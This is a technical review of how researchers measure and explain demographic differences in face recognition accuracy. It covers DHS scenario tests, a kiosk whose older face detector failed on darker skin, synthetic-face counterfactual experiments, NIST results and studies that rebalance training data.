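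DHS published a report on 158 combinations in August 2023. According to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023), it covers tests from 2019 to 2021 with 1,590 volunteers, 949 of them unique. Darker skin was associated with lower mated scores in 57% of the models, glasses caused difficulty in 96%, and women had lower scores in three quarters.

In their slides, Vemury and Sirotin give a slightly lower figure for skin tone, 85 of the 158 combinations (54%). They also report that scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as White. The result for Black volunteers is useful because they all have the same race label, so a difference between labels can't explain it. The lack of a trend among White volunteers is less informative because most of them had a lightness of 50 or more, while Black volunteers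 ranged widely and many were also above 50.

With some equipment, accuracy differs only slightly between skin tones. *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* (Biometric Update, 2022) reports that the median system in the 2021 DHS Biometric Rally identified 97% of lighter-skinned and 93% of darker-skinned volunteers, while the best systems identified over 98% of every group. *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (Biometric Update) reports that three quarters of all errors occurred when the photograph was being taken.

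Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that in 2022, nine of 40 combinations identified at least 95% of volunteers of every skin tone. Sirotin again attributed most errors to the cameras. Some cameras had trouble correctly exposing both darker and very light skin, according to MeriTalk's *DHS report facial rec results promising despite tech issues*.

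### Two kiosks and the missing race term

Cook and colleagues (2025) studied two kiosks that photograph travellers automatically. Both were already in limited use, and DHS wanted to know whether they were ready for wider deployment. All 624 volunteers used kiosk A and then kiosk B.

Kiosk A failed to acquire a usable picture of 2 people (0.32%), and kiosk B failed for 44 (7.05%). Both kiosks failed for only one person. Kiosk B failed for 24% of people with a head covering, compared with 5% of those without one, and for 15% of people with glasses, compared with 3% of those without. It failed for almost 18% of the darkest-skinned tenth of volunteers.

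Cook and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to B's failures, starting with race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, head covering and glasses. The selected model kept skin lightness, head covering, glasses and age. For a person of average age with no glasses or head covering, it predicts a failure rate of 0.45% at the lightest skin tone in the sample and 8.03% at the darkest.

For someone who wears glasses, the same coefficients give failure rates of about 3% for the lightest skin and 37% for the darkest. Asking people to take off their glasses would therefore cut that gap from about 34 percentage points to under 8. The model assumes that glasses multiply the odds of failure equally at every skin tone, and there are too few failures to test that well, but the instruction would be easy to try.

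Race did not remain in the model, although B failed on 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of White volunteers. The lightness term already accounts for any effect race has through skin lightness, as in the models of mated scores.

Race could also have had a sizeable effect at equal skin lightness without staying in the model. Cook and colleagues chose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

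BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of coefficients, n the number of people and L the likelihood of the data under the model. With 624 people, each extra coefficient adds about 6.4 to the penalty, so a term with one coefficient needs a p-value below about 0.01 to stay in the model. Race had three categories, so it needed two coefficients, which lowers the threshold to about 0.002.

Suppose that 33 of the 44 failures involved Black volunteers and 11 involved White volunteers, and that race accounts for 72% of the variation in skin lightness, as it did among Howard and colleagues' volunteers. By a rough calculation, race would then have to multiply the odds of failure more than fivefold at equal lightness to have a 50% chance of staying in the model, even if it had only one coefficient. The procedure would usually discard a race effect that doubled the odds.

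Sex also dropped out of the model, although the failure rate was 9.6% for men and 4.8% for women. The model is good evidence that skin lightness is a better predictor than race, which gives an engineer reason to examine the camera and the detection software. It provides little information about the size of the remaining effect of race.

### Tracing the fault to the face detector

Cook and colleagues suspected the software that finds the face in the picture. Kiosk B used detectors from OpenCV, a free software library. These use an older method, the Haar cascade, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles to find patterns typical of a face, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them. Poor exposure of dark skin could weaken these contrasts.

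To test this, the researchers ran OpenCV's frontal face detector on the pictures from kiosk A. They could not use kiosk B's pictures, because those were missing most of the people B had trouble with. They also tried a detector from Dlib, another free library, and a small neural network that runs in OpenCV.

OpenCV's older detector failed on 8.36% of kiosk A's pictures, close to kiosk B's 7.05%. Dlib failed on 4.02%, and the neural network found every face. The table shows how the predicted failure rate changes between the two extremes of each factor, with the other factors held fixed. A dash means the factor was dropped from the model.

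| Factor | Kiosk B | OpenCV on A's pictures | Dlib on A's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest to darkest skin | 0.45% to 8.03% | 0.28% to 24.34% | 0.32% to 5.91% |
| Without to with head covering | 1.43% to 8.89% | 1.79% to 7.27% | 1.03% to 7.94% |
| Without to with glasses | 1.43% to 9.04% | 1.79% to 11.88% | – |
| Youngest to oldest | 0.53% to 4.40% | – | – |
| Shortest to tallest | – | – | 0.02% to 22.80% |

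The study's headline result, the rise from 0.28% to 24.34%, describes OpenCV's detector on A's pictures, not the failures of either kiosk. The 24.34% figure has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 43%.

The neural network found every face in A's pictures, including the darkest, so the pictures contained enough detail for detection. Dark skin and bad light therefore did not make the failures unavoidable. The two older detectors also had different weaknesses on the same pictures, with Dlib failing mainly on tall people.

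The case against B's detector is strong but indirect, because nobody replaced it and tested the kiosk again. The rerun also used only one of the detector's two OpenCV components and did not reproduce the age effect. The order of testing is very unlikely to explain the difference between A and B. Everyone used A first, so practice or impatience could have affected the results on B, but B missed 43 people whom A had captured, and the reverse happened only once.

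An ordinary laboratory test would probably have missed the fault. The volunteers had also posed for enrolment photographs like those in identity documents. They faced the camera squarely in front of a grey background, with a neutral expression and no glasses or hat, while a member of staff checked the result. OpenCV's detector failed on only 2 of 624 people in these photographs, too few to show any demographic pattern. Enrolment changed the pose, background, eyewear and supervision at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes kept the fault from appearing.

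Mansfield found a similar pattern with the British police system. In searches with still photographs, including selfies, the correct person was always the top match among about 178,000 police images, so every group had a perfect score. Differences between groups appeared only in the live video.

DHS has reported a similar problem in a prototype for the TSA PreCheck programme at US airports. The prototype captured faces 88% to 97% of the time, with lower rates for darker skin, according to MeriTalk. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* attributes the problem to the face detection step and reports that matching worked well. By contrast, the system that checks identity documents at airports performed well for all groups in a test with more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025)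 reports that capture and matching each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant differences by age, gender, race or skin tone.

### Photographing each person under several conditions

Most scenario tests photograph people as they arrive, so makeup remains correlated with sex, and glasses with age. An experimenter can remove these correlations by photographing each person both with and without makeup or glasses.

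Busch and colleagues photographed each person at five exposure levels with two cameras. They reduced exposure by narrowing the lens aperture and increased it with stronger flash. Every demographic group therefore has pictures at every level, whereas the mugshots contained almost no very dark pictures of Caucasian men. The same pictures could also be used to test recognition. Since a narrower aperture also brings more of the scene into focus, changing only the flash would better isolate the effect of exposure.

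The gap between groups includes the effect of skin reflectance if everyone is photographed with the same flash, but excludes most of that effect if the photographer adjusts the flash until every face is equally bright. Taking both sets of pictures in the same session would be worthwhile.

To measure the effect of makeup, an experimenter could photograph each woman twice with a bare face and twice with her usual makeup. This gives mated pairs with makeup in both pictures, in one or in neither, and the experimenter knows which without using a classifier. Suppose the FNMR is 3% for women with makeup in both pictures, 2% for women with bare faces in both, and 1.5% for men. Removing makeup would then close 1 percentage point of the 1.5-point gap.

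Photographing the same person repeatedly also reduces the number of people needed. Suppose mated scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 between people and 0.03 between repeated pairs of the same person. Detecting a drop of 0.02 due to makeup with 80% probability would take about 570 women if half wore makeup, but only about 35 if every woman were photographed both with and without it. This reduction applies only to measuring the effect of makeup, not to comparing women with men.

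The order of the conditions should be random. In the makeup tutorials, the bare face always came first, so anything else that changed during filming became part of the measured effect. In a new study, half the women could arrive bare-faced and put makeup on, while the others arrive made up and take it off. A short break after removal would let any redness fade. The order of lighting levels should also vary. Every session should include people from all the groups, which would have avoided the problem with the police cadets.

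At least one reference picture should be taken on another day. Bringing people back costs more and some will not return, but same-day pictures alone would not capture many of the changes that make women harder to match.

### What new pictures cost

Much of the cost goes to people and studio time, while running another algorithm on the finished images is cheap. The 2022 rally took 11 days to run 575 volunteers through four capture systems, but the testers could combine each system with ten matchers. The images can also be reused for years. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) used the police images from 2022 to test a newer algorithm from another company.

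Recruiting people with a full range of skin tones can be harder than photographing them. Busch and colleagues recruited mainly around a university campus and found nobody in the darkest of their ten skin classes and only two people in the lightest, gaps that taking more pictures of each volunteer can't fill.

Detecting group differences in rare errors takes far more people than these tests usually have. A test needs about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 4.0% and 9.4%, like the racial gap on kiosk B. For FNMRs of 1% and 2%, it needs about 2,300 per group. A recent DHS test of selfie matching had 1,632 volunteers in total, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

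False match rates are even harder to measure in a small sample. One hundred people in a demographic group form only 4,950 non-mated pairs, so at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of false matches is about 0.5.

Mansfield avoided this problem by comparing the volunteers with the police images of strangers. At the default threshold, only seven volunteers had a false match, too few to compare groups. At a lower threshold, 33 did, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although White volunteers accounted for 45% of the walks. Using the police images gives larger numbers, but one picture in every non-mated pair is again an archive photograph with uncontrolled lighting and makeup.

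## Changing one attribute in edited and synthetic faces

Because nobody can photograph the same person with two natural skin tones, experimenters can use software to change the skin tone in a picture. They can score a pair of images, alter one attribute in one of them and score the pair again. They can attribute any difference between the scores to the alteration only if nothing else in the picture changed.

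### Editing photographs of real people

Dantcheva, Chen and Ross, who compared the makeup tutorials, also used software to add lipstick, eye makeup or a full makeover to photographs of 51 bare-faced women. Each edited picture has the same hair, lighting and expression as the original, so only the makeup can lower the score.

Comparing an edited photograph with its original also makes the pair unrealistically easy to match, because a real mated pair is never two versions of one photograph. Digital lipstick might lower the score of such a pair from 1.00 to 0.90, still well above a threshold of 0.47. A real pair that scores 0.50 would fail if makeup lowered its score by only 0.04. Comparing each version with a photograph of the same person from another day would give a better estimate of the errors that makeup causes.

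Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed skin tone. They tested gender classification, not face recognition, on 1,204 portraits closely matching those in *Gender Shades*. IBM's commercial classifier correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

Light and dark skin differed almost only in brightness in these portraits, so Muthukumar and colleagues left the colour channels unchanged. One of their methods adds a constant to the picture's brightness. The other, called optimal transport, gives the skin the brightness distribution of another skin tone while changing the picture as little as possible. Of 212 darker-skinned women, only 5 became correctly classified after lightening with the first method and 9 with the second. The researchers conclude that skin type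 by itself has a minimal effect.

"Minimal" slightly understates the effect of skin tone. The accuracy gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women was 16 percentage points, or about 34 of the 212 women. Correctly classifying nine more would close a quarter of the gap, if lightening caused no new errors. With optimal transport, the scores of darker-skinned women also moved slightly towards "female" on average, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Skin tone is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of this classifier's gap, but it may be a minor one.

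The edit also can't reproduce how a camera captures dark skin. Adding a constant to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged, so lightening a dark picture doesn't restore missing detail. If dark skin causes errors because underexposure destroys detail, this experiment won't detect the effect.

### Steering a face generator

Muthukumar and colleagues did not edit hairstyles, because they knew of no good way to change only the hair. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by using generated faces. The generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. Similar vectors give similar faces, so changing an attribute means finding the right direction to move the vector.

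1. The researchers generate 5,000 random faces, and five people rate each one for gender, skin colour, hair length and other attributes.
2. For each attribute, a linear model predicts the rating from the vector. This gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
3. They adjust each direction so that moving along it leaves the predictions for the other attributes unchanged.
4. From a random starting face, they move to a point where the attributes under study have borderline values, and then take steps in each adjusted direction.
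5. People rate the new images, and the analysis uses these ratings instead of the intended values.

The third step, orthogonalisation, is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose predicted hair length rises fastest along (1, 0) and predicted gender along (0.6, 0.8). One step along the hair direction then also changes predicted gender by 0.6. Subtracting the overlap, 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), from (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48). Moving in this new direction still changes predicted hair length but not predicted gender, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. This guarantees only that the linear model's gender prediction stays constant. The face may still look more masculine, so people rate the images again.

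Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 sets of eight faces, and they call each set a transect. Each set varies one starting face across every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Removing faces that looked fake or ambiguous left 5,713 of the 8,000 images.

### The same classifiers on real and generated faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers and tested them on their copy of the *Gender Shades* portraits and on generated faces. On the portraits, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect among faces of the same sex and hair length. In a logistic regression, gender, hair length, makeup, facial hair and age had effects, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

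They think the portraits are misleading because the darker-skinned women in them tend to have shorter hair, and their classifiers made more errors on short-haired women. Figures from Muthukumar and colleagues allow a rough check of this for IBM's classifier.

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
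| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

These figures imply a gap of about 15 points. Giving both groups the same mix of hair lengths leaves a gap of 11 to 13 points, depending on which group's mix is used, so hair length explains less than a third of the gap. Muthukumar and colleagues also found that a gap remained when they trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair. They suspect that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks are responsible, and found that the features sufficient for a "female" label included what looked like lip and eye makeup. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested different classifiers, in which hair may matter more.

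The generated faces were also not perfectly matched. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes added a beard, which may have hidden an effect of hair length among men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which a classifier could use to label dark-skinned women correctly, hiding a harmful effect of dark skin. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out both problems and say that researchers who find such a correlation can have people rate the feature and then correct for it. Until they do, the finding that skin tone had no effect remains uncertain.

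### An experiment on face recognition

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) extended the method to face recognition using EG3D, a generator with explicit control over head pose.

The researchers started with 1,000 random seed faces. From each seed, they made six "prototypes", a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (white, Black and East Asian). One person chose the 300 seeds whose prototypes looked realistic and fitted their intended groups. An algorithm then picked the 100 seeds whose face shapes differed most from one another. For each of the 600 remaining prototypes, the researchers made 16 altered versions, each with a different pose, lighting, expression or age, for a total of 10,200 images including the prototypes.

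A mated pair consists of a prototype and a version of itself, while a non-mated pair consists of a prototype and a version of one of three other prototypes of the same race and sex. This gave 12,000 mated and 36,000 non-mated pairs.

Liang and colleagues tested three public networks: SphereFace trained on VGGFace2, ArcFace trained on MS1MV3, and ArcFace trained on Glint360K. They plotted the false non-match rate (FNMR) against the false match rate (FMR) for each group.

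| Attribute | How it varied | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Head turned 15 or 30 degrees to either side | Strong differences by race for all three networks; ArcFace (Glint360K) much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Lamp above, below, left or right | Fairly small; ArcFace (MS1MV3) worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | Steps from a frown to a broad smile | All three best on white men |
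| Age | Steps younger and older | SphereFace clearly better on white faces; all three worst on Black men |

White men and women had the lowest errors overall, while differences between women and men were less consistent. Pose and expression affected the networks more than lighting and age did.

Every group had the same poses and light directions, so these cannot confound the comparison as they do in web photographs, which is an advantage over matching. But the lighting result covers only how the networks respond to pictures relit by software, not how a camera exposes dark skin.

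The experiment is also too small for the thresholds passport gates use, because each group has only 6,000 non-mated pairs, made from 100 prototypes. The curves are informative only at much looser thresholds.

### People as the source of identity

Editing a synthetic face to look older might make it look like a different person, and there is no identity record to check it against. Liang and colleagues therefore asked nine people whether each pair of images showed the same person, with five possible answers from "likely same" to "likely different". They dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. On a scale from 0 (same) to 1 (different), they counted a pair as mated, meaning that it showed the same person, if its average was at most 0.3.

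For example, the answers 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an average of 0.25, so that pair counts as mated. The researchers collected 432,000 of these judgements and 123,000 ratings of single images for age, expression, skin tone, gender and realism.

This rule can turn human mistakes into apparent errors by the network. Each group has about 2,000 pairs that the researchers made from a single prototype. Suppose people wrongly judge 5% of these to show different individuals, and the network gives them high scores. The network then appears to make 100 false matches in 6,100 non-mated pairs, an FMR of 1.6%. If people misjudge 2.5% of the pairs in another group, its FMR is 0.8%. The network would seem twice as bad on the first group even if it handled both equally well.

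People are generally better at recognising faces from their own demographic group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their judges came from different parts of the world. They point out that the judges' answers showed no statistical differences between groups, and that cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4 gave the same overall trend as 0.3. The first check makes a large difference in labelling unlikely, though similar answers may not be equally accurate. The second relies on the same judges, so it can't detect a bias that they share.

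The judges also disagreed considerably. The typical standard deviation was about 0.3, more than the 0.25 step between adjacent answers, so a pair's average is uncertain by roughly 0.1. Liang and colleagues consider this good consistency. They worried that judges might have relied on the nearly identical hairstyles within a mated pair, but found similar trends after removing the hair from the images.

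### Checking that only one attribute changed

In *CounterFace* (2024; final version presented in 2026), Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues built a larger experiment and also retested the faces that Liang and colleagues had released. For the retest, they ran an ArcFace network and used the intended identities instead of human judgements. When age changed, the false non-match rate (FNMR) ranged from 22% for white women to 35% for white men. When lighting changed, it ranged from 52% for Black women to 79% for East Asian women.

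White faces therefore had no general advantage in this retest. The retest used a different network and threshold, and the released dataset did not match the published description, so it is not an exact replication. The ranking of the groups seems to depend on such choices, which makes the original ranking weak evidence about recognition systems in general.

For their own dataset, Ramesh and colleagues edited 20 attributes in generated faces from eight groups (four ethnicities, two sexes). Software checked whether each edit was free of visible artefacts, changed the intended attribute and left the other listed attributes alone. Only 11,821 of the 26,733 pairs that passed the first two checks also passed the third. Skipping the third check raised the false non-match rate for most combinations of attribute and group, so side effects of an edit can easily be mistaken for effects of the attribute.

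The third check is imperfect too. In a survey, at least one rater confirmed the software's decision for 84% of the accepted pairs, but a majority did so for only 63%. For changes of skin tone in East Asian women, the software's decisions matched people's less than half the time.

Heavy makeup caused few failures. Amazon's commercial system failed on 2 of 75 pairs for white men and on none in the other seven groups. The older FaceNet network failed on an average of 7% of the men's pairs and less than 1% of the women's. Skin tone changes caused no failures with Amazon's system and relatively few with the five other systems.

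Despite these results, women's makeup could still cause match failures at a passport gate. Each pair consists of a picture and its edited copy, and such pairs are easier to match than two real photographs. Zero failures in 75 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, which is higher than many systems' overall FNMR. The researchers also tuned the makeup edit separately for men and women, so its strength may have differed between the sexes.

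### A percentage for each cause

In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) claim that 42% of the bias between groups comes from lighting, 31% from pose and 27% from expression. They generated 200 people in each of five groups, with ten images per person, and varied one of the three factors at a time.

The design can show how much a change in lighting lowers a network's scores, and whether it lowers one group's scores more, but it does not support the percentages. Every group has the same lighting conditions, so lighting can contribute to a gap only by lowering some groups' scores more than others'. Its share depends on how harsh the researchers make the light and how far they turn the heads. Harsher light could therefore raise the 42% without any change in the network. The three shares also add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for face shape or training data. Reaj and colleagues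 give neither a fitting method nor a margin of error.

The paper's text gives the gap between the best and worst groups as 6.3 points for ArcFace and 2.5 for AdaFace, but its table gives 4.4 and 1.3. The generator uses a recognition network to keep each person's identity constant. This tends to produce images that such networks already score as similar, so it may hide the failures the experiment is meant to detect.

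Reaj and colleagues report correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the disparities in their data and those in three real datasets. This agreement supports the overall pattern of disparities, but not how they attribute the disparities to different causes, because the real datasets do not isolate lighting, pose or expression.

### Bias from the generator

Generators learn from photographs, and if those include few people from a group, the generated faces of that group may look too much alike. This raises the group's false match rate for any network tested. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that random samples from StyleGAN2 were mostly white-looking faces.

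Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute measured the problem in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, using 4,991 generated people from 18 ancestry groups. With one generator, Geradts discarded 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Groups whose faces were more alike tended to have higher false match rates, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

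A second generator, given 1,008 of the same descriptions, produced smaller group differences. Geradts measured these with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a score is if two images show the same person than if they show two different people. Using a single formula to convert scores into ratios overstated the evidence for some groups relative to others. The groups at the extremes differed by a factor of 5 to 9 with the first generator and 2 to 3 with the second.

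The direction of the bias was more reliable than its size. In two sets of real photographs, white faces again had by far the lowest false match rates, at 0.13 and 0.17 times the average. Geradts therefore recommends using generated faces to detect bias and compare systems, but not to estimate the size of a system's bias in real cases. Geradts also advises always adding real photographs and a second generator. This is the most convincing check of synthetic faces among these studies.

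Experiments on synthetic faces can get even the direction of a single attribute's effect wrong. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested programs that rate how attractive or well made an image is. Skin lightness had a large effect on their ratings of generated faces, but on real photographs the effect nearly vanished and changed sign. The study attributes the large effect to how the generator rendered faces. A recognition network might not respond the same way, but experimenters should repeat any skin tone finding on real photographs.

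### Changing race and nothing else

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits race and gender in real photographs to test models that process images and text. The average change was about six times as large inside the face as outside it, so the clothes and background stayed nearly the same. This comparison is a useful check, but it doesn't show which facial changes amount to a change of race.

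Liang and colleagues use a classifier's race labels to determine the direction of the edit. Moving a face in that direction can change its skin, nose, lips, eyes and hair together, depending on which features tend to appear with each label in the generated images. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided classifier labels because the classifier's biases could affect the edits. Neither approach settles the dispute over which features constitute race and which merely accompany it.

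Recognition is also harder to test this way because the white and Black prototypes from one seed are not the same person, so their images can't form a mated pair. A false match rate also depends on how much the people in a set differ from one another. If the seeds are mostly white-looking faces, shifting 100 of them in one direction may produce 100 faces that people label as Black. But these will differ from one another in the ways the original faces did, which may not be how real Black people's faces differ.

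Removing images that look fake can also restore the correlations that the experiment was meant to break. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the images that people rated as fake included men with hairstyles more typical of women. Removing all the fake-looking images eliminated under 3% of the pairs, so it probably mattered little there. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed 29% of their images for looking fake or ambiguous, so the problem could be larger in their study.

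Experiments on narrower attributes, such as skin lightness, are easier to interpret. Siblings can have similar features but different skin tones, so a face with only its skin made moderately lighter or darker could belong to a real person.

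## Keeping the images and changing the algorithm

An analyst can also run several algorithms on the same photographs, which keeps the faces, lighting, makeup and poses constant. If the gap between two groups shrinks or reverses when the algorithm changes, differences between the groups' images can't be the whole explanation. If every algorithm shows the same gap, a cause in the images or the faces becomes more likely but not certain, because developers who train on similar web photographs may all have too few pictures of the same group.

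### Algorithms developed in China

For their 2019 NIST report, Grother and colleagues ran 126 algorithms on the same 195 billion non-mated pairs of application photographs of people from 24 countries. They set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 0.00003 on a separate set of mugshots. The table converts their published figures for two accurate algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Shanghai company Yitu. Each rate is for pairs of men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

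| Country of birth | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

With the Imperial algorithm, the false match rate for Chinese men is 30 times the rate for Polish men, but with Yitu's it is slightly lower. The Chinese and Polish photographs may well differ in lighting or camera, but both algorithms processed the same photographs, so neither those differences nor any natural similarity among Chinese faces is enough on its own to produce a thirtyfold gap.

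Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a rough indicator of whose faces were in the training data, but it is unreliable. Yitu said at a 2017 meeting that its data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Among other Chinese developers, the algorithms from Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua also had low rates on Chinese faces, but those from SenseTime and Deepglint had the usual high rates across East Asia. The few algorithms from developers in India and Bangladesh showed no corresponding advantage on South Asian faces.

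Yitu's algorithm also narrowed the gap between Nigerian and Polish men, from 14-fold to about 3-fold, and nothing suggests that its developers had unusually many Nigerian photographs. A better network or more training data may therefore explain part of the improvement on Chinese faces too. NIST only tested finished products, so its results cannot separate these causes.

### Gaps that most algorithms share

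Somali faces had the highest FMR with almost every algorithm. Grother and colleagues doubted that mislabelled pictures caused this, because the high rates also appeared between Somalis and Ethiopians, and one person is unlikely to have records under both countries. The sample included 1,974 Somali men, so it was not tiny either. Most of the Somali women wore headdresses that left only the face visible, which might raise their FMR, but the men almost never wore them.

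Most algorithms gave women an FMR two to five times that of men. The difference could come from women's faces or hairstyles, or from the training data. MS1MV2, a widely used public training set, contains roughly 59,600 men and 22,500 women, going by a classifier's labels. Researchers can test whether the training data contributes by retraining one network on different data.

### Changing the share of women in the training data

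In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) varied the algorithm using two training sets and three loss functions, the formulas that penalise a network's mistakes during training. For each combination, they trained the same kind of network on five subsets of the training set, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women. The subsets from MS1MV2, one of the two training sets, each had 22,499 people and about 1.9 million images.

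The table shows FNMRs for the most accurate combination, MS1MV2 with a loss like ArcFace's, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Each cell lists the women's rate first. IJB-B is the harder set of web photographs and video frames.

| Women in training data | MORPH Caucasian | MORPH African-American | IJB-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3% / 9.1% | 1.7% / 5.2% | 80.6% / 64.6% |
| 75% | 2.4% / 1.4% | 1.2% / 0.6% | 75.8% / 61.8% |
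| 50% | 2.6% / 0.8% | 1.6% / 0.3% | 72.9% / 48.3% |
| 25% | 3.5% / 0.8% | 1.4% / 0.2% | 77.1% / 56.6% |
| 0% | 5.1% / 0.5% | 2.1% / 0.2% | 79.6% / 61.2% |

Training on equal numbers of women and men did not equalise accuracy, and the FNMR for Caucasian women in MORPH was still about three times that for men. The gap was smallest with 75% women in all three columns, and also on the Notre Dame portraits, where there were almost no failures. The paper's abstract states that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion contradict this. For Caucasians, going from 50% to 75% women reduced the gap mainly by making the network less accurate on men.

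Training on women alone reversed the gap in the mugshots, so the training data can determine which sex has more errors on a fixed set of pictures. On IJB-B, however, women still had the higher FNMR when the network was trained only on women. A shortage of women in training can't explain that gap, so the pictures or the faces are more likely causes there.

The researchers balanced the number of people but did not equalise image quality, pose, lighting, makeup or hairstyle. A subset with more women therefore probably also has more makeup and long hair, and the experiment changes all of these together. Using race and age classifiers, the researchers found nearly the same racial mix in every subset, though the mostly male subsets contained somewhat older people. They trained each network only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

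### Balancing race

Experiments on race have given similar results. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) describes networks trained on datasets with various racial mixes and tested on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a set of web photographs of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people. Some skewed mixes gave more even accuracy across the four groups than the balanced mix, sometimes by a wide margin.

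One possible reason is that a head count treats everyone with the same label as interchangeable. In *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score how strongly each person's pictures showed the features it associated with their labelled ethnicity. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from whichever group had the lowest average score. Networks trained on the remaining people were fairer and more accurate than networks trained after removing the same number of people at random.

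This is good evidence that equal head counts are a poor definition of balance, but it's less clear why the method works. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that some low-scoring people may have the wrong label. A classifier may also be less certain about blurred or badly lit pictures, so the procedure could be selecting better images without anyone measuring their quality. The procedure also removes people whose appearance falls between the categories, and a network trained this way might recognize them less accurately.

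### Balancing facial hair within the same men

*Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* controls the training data most tightly. It drew on a large web collection for 5,000 men who each had at least 12 clean-shaven pictures and at least 12 with a beard or moustache. Every training set used 12 pictures of each man and the same 60,000 pictures of women. Only the share of men's pictures with facial hair changed, and the researchers trained each version five times.

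The table gives the networks' d′ between mated and non-mated scores for men in MORPH, with African-American men first and Caucasian men second.

| Test pair | Trained on facial hair only | Trained on half and half | Trained on clean-shaven only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 5.12 / 5.16 | 5.18 / 5.34 | 5.17 / 5.35 |
| One with facial hair | 5.19 / 4.52 | 5.36 / 5.00 | 5.29 / 4.76 |
| Both with facial hair | 5.91 / 5.50 | 6.00 / 5.65 | 5.75 / 5.36 |

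Balanced training generally helped, but neither it nor more data made the three kinds of pair equally easy. With a network trained on 12 million pictures, d′ ranged from 7.95 for Caucasian pairs with one bearded picture to 11.01 for African-American pairs with two.

Comparing bearded and clean-shaven pictures of the same men removes differences between people, but it does not balance image quality, since the two sets of pictures may have been taken in different years, with different cameras or under different lighting.

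### Balancing the quality of the test images

Wu and Bowyer balanced the test images instead of the training data. They point out that test sets described as "balanced" usually have equal numbers of people and images per group, which hardly matters when the test compares pairs of images. To check this, they drew 200 people with 15 images each from every group, then 100 with 20 and 50 with 25, and the score distributions stayed much the same.

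The groups in their own test set differ in number of people but have similar pose, brightness and quality scores. They ran five networks on it, two of which had the same architecture and loss but different training data (MS1MV2 and the larger Glint360K). Comparing those two isolates the effect of the training set. The table shows FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 100,000.

| Group | Women, MS1MV2 | Men, MS1MV2 | Women, Glint360K | Men, Glint360K |
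|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 18.4% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 3.2% |
| White | 9.9% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Black | 8.4% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Indian | 5.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

For Indian people the gap between the sexes reverses. The published percentages are all multiples of a ninth of a percentage point, which suggests 900 mated pairs per group. If so, women had 13 failures and men had 25, and the reversal could be due to chance. The evidence that Indian women improved more than men is stronger, because women's failures fell from 49 to 13 on the same pairs while men's fell only from 40 to 25.

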